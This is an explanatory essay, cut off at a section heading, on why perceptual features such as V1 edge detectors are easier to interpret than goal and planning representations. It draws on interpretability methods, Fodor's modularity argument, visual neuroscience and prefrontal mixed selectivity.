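# Why perception-like features are easier to interpret than planning and goal circuits

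## The claim, its history and how to test it

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of a brain or an artificial neural network by what happens inside it. So far, researchers can describe in some detail how networks detect edges, curves and words, but they know much less about how a network holds a goal, compares possible actions or settles on a plan. The study of brains shows the same imbalance.

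Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond to edges tilted at a particular angle. To find a neuron's preferred angle, an experimenter shows an animal a bar of light, turns it a few degrees at a time and counts the neuron's spikes at each angle. Plotted as a curve, the counts might peak at 45 degrees. The experimenter controls the cause, and the response follows within a fraction of a second. The resulting label, "edges at about 45 degrees, in this small patch of the visual field", is a decent first description of what the neuron does.

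A plan to reach a distant place is much harder to study experimentally. Someone walking to a railway station across town can't see the station, and her view and movements change at every corner. If roadworks block a street, she takes another and still gets there. Something in her brain must represent the station, because otherwise her left turn at the church would make no sense. But an experimenter can't show her destination on a screen at a series of angles, and her left turn doesn't identify it, since she would make the same turn to reach the bakery next to the station.

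### Features, circuits and the tools for studying them

A feature is a property of the input or of the system's own state that a unit or direction of activity inside the system represents. A unit is a single neuron, real or artificial. A direction is a pattern of activity across many units in fixed proportions. For example, an image classifier might represent the presence of a dog's snout with either a unit or a direction.

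Researchers also use "feature" for whatever inside the network does the representing, often using both senses in the same paper. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* borrows two terms from philosophy to separate these meanings: the content is what the system represents, and the vehicle is the activity that carries it. In a dog classifier, the content might be dogs or merely fluffy things, and the vehicle is the activity in whichever layer represents them. "Feature" as defined above means the content.

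A feature is perception-like if the present input fixes its value, as with a feature for an edge, a curve or a word. A goal representation is internal activity that stands for an outcome the system is steering towards, and changing this activity changes the system's behaviour. Planning means using an internal representation of later actions, or of their outcomes, to choose present actions. Search is planning that compares several possible courses of action before choosing one, so a walker who recalls the only route she knows is planning without searching.

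A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which some of them produce others or behaviour. For instance, a unit that detects the corner of a box could be excited by one unit that detects horizontal edges and another that detects vertical ones, and fire only when both are active. Anyone who knows the two inputs and the strengths of the connections can predict when the corner unit will fire.

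Superposition spoils this tidy picture. It means storing more features than there are units, so that one unit takes part in several unrelated features. Suppose a network has two units and needs three features: dog, car and rain. It can give them three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

$$\text{dog} = (1, 0), \quad \text{car} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \text{rain} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

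We read a feature by multiplying the activity by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. When only the dog is present, "dog" reads 1 and the other two features read −½, and a threshold at zero removes the negative readings. When dog and car are both present, each reads ½, weaker but still usable. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the activity is zero, so a dog in a car in the rain produces the same activity as an empty scene. The scheme therefore works well when the features seldom occur together. It also makes the first unit hard to label, because its value changes with all three features.

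Superposition is one explanation for why single neurons often respond to several kinds of feature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this happens in brains as well as in artificial networks, and that attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) are no easier to label than neurons.

The discussion below relies mainly on two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from a network's internal activity. The usual form is linear: $f(\mathbf{h}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activity values, training sets the numbers in $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With enough labelled sentences, a researcher might train such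 a probe to detect from a language model's activity whether the text is in French. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activity, either by removing some of it (ablation) or by adding to it (steering), and observes the effect. For example, a researcher might silence the corner unit and check whether the network still recognises boxes.

### Four tests

A claim to understand some variable inside a network, whether an edge or a destination, can face four tests.

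1. Decoding: can a probe read the variable from internal activity?
2. Intervention: when a researcher changes that activity, does behaviour change in the way the label would lead one to expect?
3. Mechanism: do researchers know the circuit that computes the variable?
4. Prediction: does the account correctly predict what the system will do in situations that nobody used in building it?

A system can easily pass the decoding test and fail the intervention test, and much confusion about planning comes from treating the two as one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a system that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, yet the task needs no planning. When the system prints 4, it needs to hold only the number 4 and a rule for adding 2. If a researcher trains a probe to name the number three steps ahead, the probe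 will learn to map 4 to 10, but the 10 comes from the probe's own weights. The system contains no 10 that a researcher could remove, and nothing about 10 helped cause it to print 4.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines planning in a language model by cause and effect. The model must represent a later word or idea, and that representation must cause the model to write a context in which the word or idea fits. For example, a model completing a sentence about the capital of Texas may already have activity for "Austin" when it writes "is". That activity would meet the second condition only if it helped cause the "is". It probably didn't, since "is" would be the obvious next word even without any representation of Austin. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that an internal feature encode a future word, and that changing the feature change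 the words that come before that future word.

Probes remain useful as long as researchers compare them with a baseline. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the word fragment (token) that a model would produce *k* places ahead in general text. Accuracy fell steadily as *k* grew. At eight places ahead, the probes were statistically indistinguishable from a guess based on how common each token is, at every layer of all three models. So linear probes can recover little about distant tokens from these models on ordinary text, which makes a strong signal at a special position, such as the end of a line of verse, worth investigating. Such a signal would still show only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

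The intervention test can also mislead, because removing activity can disrupt a behaviour without that activity representing the goal. A woman walking to the station won't get there if she is blindfolded, but that doesn't mean her eyes store the destination. A more convincing intervention would swap one piece of activity and change where she goes, perhaps to the harbour, while leaving her ability to walk there intact.

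Even a successful probe would not reveal the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (adding numbers on a circle, as on a clock face). People do this by adding and carrying over. The network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which express numbers as waves, and researchers recognised it only afterwards. A probe for the correct answer would have succeeded at once without revealing this method.

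The prediction test is the hardest to dispute. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Perception-like features can fail this test too. Some image models recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who labelled a unit "fish" from holiday photographs, when it also relied on the fingers, would mispredict how strongly it responds to fish in an aquarium.

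### Fodor's older version of the claim

The suspicion that science can explain perception but not planning is older than today's neural networks. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor divided the mind into input systems, which handle perception and language, and central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do. He thought cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on the central systems and might have serious hope of understanding only the input systems.

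Fodor's reason is that perception is encapsulated, meaning that it works from its present input and a private store of information, without access to the rest of what the organism knows. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and knows they are equal. Fodor's later summary, *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), places perception between a blink reflex and a chess move. You blink when a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, even if you trust the friend. A chess move depends on whether the player wants to win, what she knows about the game, what she thinks her opponent believes, and so on without any obvious limit. Perception draws inferences, as a chess player does, but like the blink it ignores most of what the person knows. A scientist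 can therefore work out how vision gets from an image to a shape without first having a theory of everything in the viewer's head.

Central systems offer no such convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out Fodor's argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Settling beliefs is a global process. Any piece of knowledge might turn out to bear on any question, even botany on astronomy (Fodor's word for this is "isotropic"). And how well a belief fares depends on the whole body of beliefs, for example on whether accepting it keeps the whole simple ("Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine).
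3. An encapsulated system can't carry out a global process, because it lacks access to most of the information.
4. Modules are encapsulated systems.
5. So central systems are not modules.

Fodor's pessimism about science rested on two further premises. First, he expected that if every process can draw on all the available information, the brain will have no distinct structure for each function, leaving neuropsychologists nothing to match up with thought. Second, he held that successful science finds simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in place, and that a global system has none. He summed this up in a mock law, the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science": the more global a process is, "the less anybody understands it". Planning falls under this law on two counts, because a plan depends on both beliefs about the world and what the planner wants.

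Critics have attacked both parts of the argument, the one about perception and the one about planning. In speech perception, people who hear a cough in place of the first sound of "*eel" report hearing "wheel" when the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange, so knowledge does seem to affect what they hear. Fodor replied that a counterexample must show information from outside the module changing perception itself, rather than the judgement that follows it, and must do so under normal conditions, not only when the signal is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence that beliefs alter vision as weaker than its advocates suppose. The dispute matters less here because perception can differ from planning as long as it draws on much less of what the organism knows, even if some outside knowledge occasionally affects it.

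Fodor's argument about central cognition looks weaker. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, objects that Fodor based it on an analogy with how scientists confirm theories and hardly at all on studies of people reasoning or making decisions. Preferring the simplest overall set of beliefs may be a rule of good reasoning, but people may not follow it. Wilson also finds it unclear what a "global" effect on thought would be.

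In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), the psychologist Steven Pinker takes the same point further. He argues that a scientific theory is the work of thousands of scientists over centuries, while a single brain makes a common-sense inference in seconds, using rules of thumb and often getting it wrong. Fodor had given the example of learning that there will be no wind tomorrow, which upsets a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Pinker replies that even a very stupid program could check for wind before sailing and skip the check before driving.

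Pinker also argues that a process can depend on everything at once and still run on an ordinary mechanism, which bears directly on interpretability. His example is a constraint-satisfaction network, in which each unit stands for one possible reading of a small part of a scene, such as "this corner is nearer than that one". Units excite each other if their readings fit together and inhibit each other if their readings clash. Given a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in two ways, the network settles into one consistent cube, even though every step is local. Such a process can even be easy to understand, but the designers of this network labelled its units, and the units of a brain or a trained network don't come with labels.

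The most direct reply is *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science* (2019), by another psychologist, Gregory Murphy. He reviewed the 35 years since Fodor's book and found massive advances in research on central processes, including decision making and analogy. Murphy concludes that these advances falsify Fodor's prediction, and that Fodor never gave a clear argument for why the complexity of central systems should put them beyond study.

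This seems decisive against the strong reading of Fodor, on which central processes resist science altogether. The comparative reading survives, because Murphy allows that central processes may well be "messier" than input systems, and the First Law is itself a comparison. Progress in the psychology of decisions also doesn't settle how well we understand the circuits. A theory can predict which of two gambles people will choose, and so pass a version of the prediction test for behaviour, without anyone knowing which neurons compare the gambles. We need to look at the cases to judge whether Fodor's own explanation, encapsulation, accounts for the difference in actual brains and networks.

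### Three claims that often run together

The claim that goals are harder to interpret than percepts can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The claim can mean that goals are harder to find than perceptual features. To find an edge detector, a researcher varies the picture and looks for activity that varies with it. A goal isn't shown in the picture, so the researcher has to infer it from the system's behaviour and then look for activity that stays constant while the views and movements change. If the guess is wrong, the search may find nothing, or find something else that happened to correlate with the guessed goal.

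The claim can also mean that goals are harder to explain once found. Suppose researchers find the brain activity that represents a walker's destination, the station, and change it so that she goes to the harbour instead. They have passed the decoding and intervention tests, but they may still not know how her brain chose the station or how that goal leads her to turn left at the church. A goal might also be very hard to find but have a simple circuit behind it, particularly if the goal is as plain as a compass direction. Comparing the easiest problem in vision with one of the hardest in planning would be misleading, because perception also includes hard problems, such as recognising a friend's face in a crowd.

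Finally, it can mean that claims about goals are harder to verify. If a feature is labelled an edge detector, the label implies how it should respond to any picture, so a doubtful researcher can test it by showing the system another one. A goal label implies which choices the system will make, many of them in situations that have not come up, so rival labels can fit everything observed so far. For example, a left turn at the church fits both a trip to the station and a trip to the bakery next door, and the two explanations would predict different routes only if the bakery moved.

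## The primary visual cortex, the standard example of success

Hubel and Wiesel (1959) reported the original experiment with the tilted bar of light in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*. They recorded from several hundred neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, of 24 cats and studied 45 closely, spending two to nine hours on each. V1 has since become the usual example of a part of the cortex that scientists understand, so it is a good indication of how much they can learn about a cortical area when research goes well.

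Hubel and Wiesel shone a small spot of light at one place after another and noted where it changed a neuron's firing. The area where light has an effect is the neuron's receptive field. Light made the neuron fire more in some parts of the field, which they called excitatory, and suppressed firing in others, which they called inhibitory. Neurons that carry signals out of the retina typically have round fields, with a disc of one kind inside a ring of the other. In the cortex, Hubel and Wiesel found the two kinds side by side, often as a long strip of one kind with the other on both sides.

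One neuron's receptive field had a vertical excitatory strip between two inhibitory flanks. A vertical slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees long, made the neuron fire strongly. A horizontal slit of the same size had no effect, and neither did a large spot that covered the whole field. The map of the field explains these responses. The vertical slit fills the excitatory strip and misses the flanks. The horizontal slit crosses a small part of the strip and larger parts of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancel.

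The cats were under anaesthetic throughout, and a drug held their eyes still. Their neurons responded to edges even though the animals were in no condition to want or expect anything, which fits Fodor's view that perception works largely on its own.

### From a map to a formula

The map becomes a formula once every point in the receptive field has a number, positive where light excites the neuron and negative where light inhibits it:

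$$r = f\Big(\sum_{x,y} K(x,y)\, I(x,y)\Big)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the image at each point, $K(x,y)$ is the weight of that point, and $r$ is the firing rate. Neuroscientists call the set of weights a linear filter. The function $f$ is a nonlinearity, and the simplest choice turns negative sums into zero, since a firing rate can't be negative.

A filter of nine pixels is enough to reproduce what Hubel and Wiesel saw:

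$$K = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each bright pixel has the value 1 and each dark pixel has the value 0. A bright line down the middle column gives a sum of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A bright line along the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and an image that is bright all over also gives 0. If the vertical line moves one column to the right, the sum is −3 and the neuron does not fire.

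Hubel and Wiesel called neurons of this kind simple cells. About half the neurons in V1 meet their definition, and they called the rest complex cells. A typical complex cell also responds only to bars near a certain angle, but the bar can be anywhere in its field and either lighter or darker than the background. No single filter can do this, because if a light bar on a grey background gives a positive sum, a dark bar gives the same sum with a minus sign, which the nonlinearity sets to zero.

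The standard account of complex cells, the energy model, uses two filters. They have the same orientation and the same stripe width, but the stripes of one sit a quarter of a cycle further along than those of the other. The model squares the output of each filter and adds the squares. Suppose the image is a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave, and let the phase $\varphi$ measure how far the stripes have shifted, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of light and dark. The first filter then gives $A\cos\varphi$ and the second $A\sin\varphi$, so the response is

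$$R = (A\cos\varphi)^2 + (A\sin\varphi)^2 = A^2(\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi) = A^2.$$

The total response does not depend on the phase. The first filter supplies all of it at 0 degrees and three quarters of it at 30 degrees, and the second filter supplies all of it at 90 degrees. Swapping light for dark shifts the phase by 180 degrees, which reverses the sign of both outputs but leaves their squares unchanged. The response still depends on orientation, because $A$ is large only when the grating's orientation and stripe width match those of the filters.

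*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments that looked for these two filters in real neurons. Experimenters showed cats tens of thousands of images and analysed which patterns tended to come before a spike. For most complex cells, they found two striped patterns about a quarter of a cycle apart. This is good evidence for the model, though slightly weaker than it sounds, because the analysis is especially suited to finding squared terms. In monkeys, the same method found more filters for some cells, including some that suppress firing.

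The formula doesn't specify how neurons carry it out. To explain anatomically how the cortex builds up its receptive fields, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) proposed in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* that a complex cell receives connections from many simple cells. These simple cells share an orientation but have slightly different positions, so one of them will fire wherever the bar falls.

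### Why these filters?

A fairly simple theory explains why a visual system would end up with filters like these. It starts from photographs and uses no recordings from neurons. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), assumed that the cortex describes each small patch of an image as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by an activity $a_i$. They asked which set of patterns would describe natural images accurately while leaving most of the activities near zero for any one image. A code with this second property is sparse. Their program searched for the patterns and activities that minimise

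$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty on activity, where $\lambda$ sets its weight and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. One choice of $S$ is the absolute value. With $\sigma$ = 1, two units with activities 1 and 0 then have a total penalty of 1, while two units with activities of 0.71 each have a total penalty of 1.42, although the sum of the squares is about the same. The penalty therefore favours codes in which a few units account for most of the activity.

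Olshausen and Field took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, and began with 192 random patterns. For each patch the program found the best activities, and every hundred patches it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the average cost. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the patterns had turned into short striped patches, each with its own position, angle and stripe width. They looked like the receptive fields of simple cells, though the match was not exact. The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for the fields of simple cells.

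This works because natural scenes are full of edges, and one unit that matches an edge can represent what would otherwise take many units. An older method, principal components analysis, finds the patterns that capture the most variation in brightness, without penalizing activity. Its patterns spread across the whole image patch, and most look nothing like receptive fields. Scrambling the phases of the images leaves these patterns looking the same, so the method does not capture how waves line up to form an edge.

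A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), considered codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. This resembles superposition, except that every pattern still has its own unit, so a researcher who finds one of these units can hope to label it.

The theory shows that accuracy and sparseness are enough to produce filters of this type, but not that the cortex acquired them for that reason. Olshausen and Field expected several related learning rules to produce similar results. They also left open why some simple cells respond to only one direction of movement and where complex cells come from. Later evidence from monkeys is encouraging, however. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* found that networks that began with filters from sparse coding predicted the activity of V1 neurons much better than networks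 that began with the standard striped filters found in textbooks, especially for neurons that respond to complicated patterns.

### How much the models predict

By the early 2000s, neuroscientists had formulas for the cells of V1 and a theory of why such cells exist. Carandini and colleagues proposed a strict test of both. By their standard, neuroscientists know what the system does only if their models can predict how its neurons will respond to any image, natural scenes included. This is the earlier prediction test applied to neurons instead of behaviour.

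The weighted sum predicts responses best in neurons early in the visual pathway. In one experiment, researchers flickered a spot of light at random over a neuron in a guinea pig's retina and recorded the neuron's spikes for 100 seconds. They correlated the spikes with the light just before them to estimate how much weight the light at each recent moment had in the neuron's response. Their prediction of the neuron's response to new flicker, averaged over 20 repeats, captured 81% of the variance. But this was a single cell, and the new flicker had the same average brightness and contrast as the old. If the contrast changes, the neuron adjusts its sensitivity within a fraction of a second or so, and the old weights no longer fit.

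Natural images are a harder test, partly because contrast changes constantly as the eyes move. Carandini and colleagues report an estimate for V1 from monkeys that watched films imitating what a neuron's receptive field receives when the eyes explore a photograph. Conventional models predicted about 40% of the explainable variance in the neurons' responses. Explainable variance excludes noise, the small differences in a neuron's responses to the same image, which no model could predict. If half of a neuron's variance is noise, a model that predicts 20% of the total variance predicts 40% of the explainable variance.

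For V4, an area further along the visual pathway, the figure was about 10%, based on unpublished data and a model that ignored the timing of responses. The three percentages aren't directly comparable, because the retinal one was measured with artificial flicker and not corrected for noise. Still, Carandini and colleagues agreed that the models get substantially worse from the retina to the cortex, and one section of their review concludes that in areas like V4 "most of the knowable is still unknown".

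So the difficulty starts well before planning. V4 is part of the visual system, and researchers can control the images an animal sees as easily as Hubel and Wiesel could. V4 may still be hard to interpret partly because its neurons respond to more than the image. In monkeys searching for a target, attention changed how strongly V4 neurons responded and even which orientations they responded to, so their activity depended partly on what the animal was looking for.

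### The other 85%

The most sceptical contributor to the 2005 review was Bruno Olshausen, by then known for the theory of sparse coding. He and Field had estimated that as much as 85% of V1's function remained unexplained. The slides for a 2004 talk by Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, give the calculation:

$$\underbrace{0.4}_{\text{share of cells studied}} \times \underbrace{(0.3 \text{ to } 0.4)}_{\text{share of variance explained}} = 0.12 \text{ to } 0.16$$

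That leaves 84 to 88% unexplained. The variance figure comes from experiments with natural images like those above. The share of cells is based mostly on an estimate of how many neurons electrodes miss. Olshausen estimated that recordings miss 5 to 10% of neurons because their electrical signals are too small to detect, 5 to 10% because they seem not to respond to images, and 50 to 60% because they rarely fire. These groups overlap, so he called 40% a generous figure for the remainder.

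Plausible assumptions can explain why experimenters miss so many quiet neurons. Calculations of the brain's energy supply suggest that neurons in the cortex average about one spike per second. Suppose their firing rates follow an exponential distribution with that average, with many slow neurons and a few fast ones. An experimenter who overlooks every neuron slower than one spike per second would then miss $1 - 1/e$ of them, or 63%, and would measure an average of two spikes per second among the rest.

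Olshausen and Field gave five reasons why the standard picture of V1 falls short:

1. Electrodes find a biased sample of neurons, as just described.
2. Most experiments use bars, spots and gratings. In a nonlinear system, responses to simple images needn't predict responses to their combinations, and testing everything is hopeless: a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey allows more than $10^{100}$ images.
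3. Theories are biased too. Researchers prefer to publish cases in which a theory works, and the division into simple and complex cells may partly reflect how they chose to test the cells. The idea that V1 detects edges is also doubtful as an account of its purpose, because such filters can't reliably find even the outline of an object.
4. Neurons in V1 depend heavily on one another. In the layer that receives most of the signals from the eyes, other inputs may account for 60 to 80% of the variance in a neuron's response.
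5. Models fail on natural scenes in ways that a small correction won't mend. They often predict a burst of firing that never comes, or miss one that does.

The 85% is best read as a rough estimate of how much is unknown, since it counts every unstudied neuron as wholly unexplained, although many might follow the familiar formulas. The models behind the 30 to 40% also left out several effects already known to physiologists, and Carandini and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet combined those effects in one model and tested it on natural films. However, a later survey from the Allen Institute suggests that the worry about sampling was justified. It found that fewer than 10% of 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice responded as the textbook model predicts. About two thirds of the others responded reliably but in more specialised ways, and the rest did not respond reliably to anything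 in the experiment.

### A network that imitates the visual cortex

Twenty years after the review, researchers can predict the visual cortex much better, with a method that involves hardly any theory of vision. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice while the animals watched films, and trained an artificial network to predict the recordings. (A foundation model is a network that learns from a very large and varied collection of data, so that others can adapt it to new tasks.)

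Their network has four parts. The first uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out how the screen looks from there. The second estimates the animal's state from its running speed and pupil size. Both feed into the third part, the core, a large network that converts the film into visual features. The last part, the readout, picks one location in the image for each neuron and takes a weighted sum of the core's features at that location. This is Hubel and Wiesel's receptive field again, except that the weights apply to learned features instead of spots of light.

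Wang and colleagues trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the rest of the model to new mice. The idea is that mice share most of their visual processing, and a short recording is enough to fit the details that differ.

Wang and colleagues scored the predictions by normalised correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity divided by the highest value a perfect model could reach given the noise. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of film shown to a new mouse was enough for the median neuron to exceed 0.65, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. In the simplest case, explained variance is the square of the correlation, so 0.65 corresponds to about 42%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 40% from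 2005, because those experiments used monkeys and other films, and Wang and colleagues measured a fluorescent signal of neural activity about six times a second. A fairer comparison is with the best earlier model of the same kind. On that model's own recordings, their design raised the correlation by 25 to 46%.

More important for the prediction test, the network also predicted responses to types of image absent from its training on natural films: still photographs, drifting patches of stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. With 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural film, the median correlation for drifting stripes rose above 0.55. Wang and colleagues also repeated the classic experiment on the network by showing it patterns at different angles. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for an angle, the network's preferred angle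 differed from the real one by a median of 4 degrees. These results answer much of Olshausen and Field's complaint about natural scenes, at least for mice.

The network predicted three higher visual areas about as well as V1, which weakens the idea that prediction must get worse with each step from the eye. It doesn't overturn the result for V4, because the areas, animals and measures all differ. But part of the poor score in 2005 may have reflected a shortage of data. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to having more data.

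Removing the part that tracks the animal's state lowered accuracy by only 2.8%. But the mice had nothing to do except watch, so their goals had little chance to matter.

### Does a network that predicts neurons explain them?

An exact duplicate of a mouse would predict the original's neurons perfectly, but it wouldn't explain them. The same objection applies to the core of Wang and colleagues' network. Researchers can read every weight in it, but they can't readily tell from the weights what the features are or why the cortex needs them. The energy model is much less accurate, but school trigonometry is enough to derive from it that a complex cell's response won't depend on phase.

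Carandini and colleagues distinguished what a neuron computes from how it produces its response. They wanted a compact description of the computation, built from simple parts such as filters and squaring. A large network is not a compact description, and because it need not work as the cortex does, it doesn't directly show how the neuron produces its response.

Anatomy can help with the second question. The MICrONS project recorded neurons in about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, then imaged the tissue with an electron microscope to trace the connections. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, followed the outputs of 148 of these neurons to 4,811 others. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, even across layers and areas. To check that proximity alone didn't explain this, the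 team compared connected pairs with unconnected pairs whose branches came within five micrometres of each other. They also used the network to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Among neurons whose branches came that close, only similarity in what they respond to predicted which would connect. This is a general tendency and doesn't show which connections give a particular cell its preferred angle.

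The best argument for predictive networks is that they help researchers find compact descriptions. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, trained a network on the responses of V1 neurons to 5,100 photographs. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were each predicted to excite the neuron to at least 85% of its response to the best image they could find. They first checked the method on simulated cells. It produced 20 nearly identical patches of stripes for a simple cell and stripes in many different phases for a complex cell, as the energy model predicts.

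Real neurons filled the range between these two extremes, which supports Olshausen's suspicion that "simple" and "complex" are not separate types. In many neurons, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other accepted almost any piece of a certain texture. Nobody had described this arrangement before. Such neurons might help find the boundary of an object whose texture differs from its background. When the researchers showed the generated images to the same mice, the neurons responded at 75% of their best level on average, fairly close to the 85% the network had predicted.

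The researchers still had to look at the images and think of the description themselves, and some neurons may have no short description. But the procedure turns an opaque predictor into a source of hypotheses that researchers can test with another recording. It depends on being able to show the animal any image the program suggests, and researchers lose that freedom when they study plans in the prefrontal cortex.

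## The prefrontal cortex, where models of planning are still contested

The prefrontal cortex lies behind the forehead, and damage to it leaves much behaviour intact. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, point out that simple links between a stimulus and a response survive such damage, as does the ability to repeat a choice. Mice without any cortex can solve spatial memory tasks. But animals with prefrontal damage adapt poorly when an experimenter reverses which option brings a reward, and people with such damage struggle when different goals matter at different times. Shallice and Burgess (1991) sent three patients with frontal injuries to run errands in a shopping street. The patients did well on intelligence tests but organised the errands badly and left some undone.

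This evidence shows that planning often needs the prefrontal cortex, but not what its neurons represent. Hubel and Wiesel's method doesn't help much here, because it relies on neurons responding to one variable in roughly the same way whatever else is going on. A prefrontal neuron might respond to a picture of a shoe only if it was the second picture shown and the monkey has to remember it. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues wrote that single prefrontal neurons often give "remarkably complex responses that defy deep understanding of their contribution to behaviour".

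### Neurons tuned to combinations

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if its response to a combination of variables can't be split into a separate response to each.

A small example shows why a brain might need such neurons. A monkey sees a coloured frame (the context) and then a coloured disc (the stimulus). Each is either red or green, and the monkey has to press a lever if the colours are the same. One neuron fires only for a red frame and another only for a red disc. A third neuron reads them out: it signals "same" if the weighted sum of their activity, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If a firing neuron has activity 1 and a silent one has activity 0, the readout must satisfy four conditions:

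| Frame | Disc | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | same | $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$ |
| green | green | same | $0 > \theta$ |
| red | green | different | $w_1 < \theta$ |
| green | red | different | $w_2 < \theta$ |

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 < 2\theta$. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works.

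We can now add a neuron that fires only when the frame and the disc are both red. If the first two neurons have weights of −1, the new one has a weight of 2, and the threshold is −½, the sum is 0 when the colours match and −1 when they differ, so the readout is always right. The new neuron's response has to be nonlinear. A neuron that just added the two signals, firing weakly for one red item and twice as strongly for two, would not help, because the readout can already add them.

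There are 16 ways to sort the four situations into two groups. A linear readout of the two simple neurons can produce 14 of them, all except "same" and "different". With the combination neuron it can produce all 16.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both the pictures and their order. In some blocks, it then had to recognise the sequence when it appeared again. In others, it had to pick the two pictures out of an array by looking at them in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two kinds of memory test made 24 conditions.

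If each neuron had responded to only one variable, or to a sum of them, the average activity in the 24 conditions could have varied in at most 8 independent ways: one for the overall level, one for the kind of test, and three for each of the two pictures. Rigotti and colleagues estimated this number, called the dimensionality, by counting how many ways of sorting the conditions a linear readout could learn. On correct trials it was close to the maximum of 24. On error trials it fell, although a readout could still identify the pictures. The monkeys apparently still remembered what they saw, but their neurons had lost some of the combinations that make the information easy to use.

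Rigotti and colleagues also altered the data so that each neuron's average response no longer distinguished, for example, the two kinds of test. A readout of the whole population could still distinguish them. This is possible because a neuron may fire for picture A in one test and for picture B in the other. Its average is then the same in both tests, but anyone who knows which picture was shown can infer the test from whether the neuron fired. An experimenter who checked these neurons one at a time for a "test neuron" would have found none, even though the population carried the information.

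Mixed selectivity makes labelling neurons much more laborious than in the primary visual cortex, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and no experiment on a live animal can repeat all of them often enough to average out the noise. Mixed selectivity also differs from superposition, in which features share units but, in the simplest case, still combine additively. Researchers disagree about how common strong mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas, though more in the prefrontal one, while *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) describes mixing as mostly nonlinear. Some of the disagreement may come from the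 tasks, since neurons are probably less likely to represent a combination that the monkey never needs.

### One decision, several possible mechanisms

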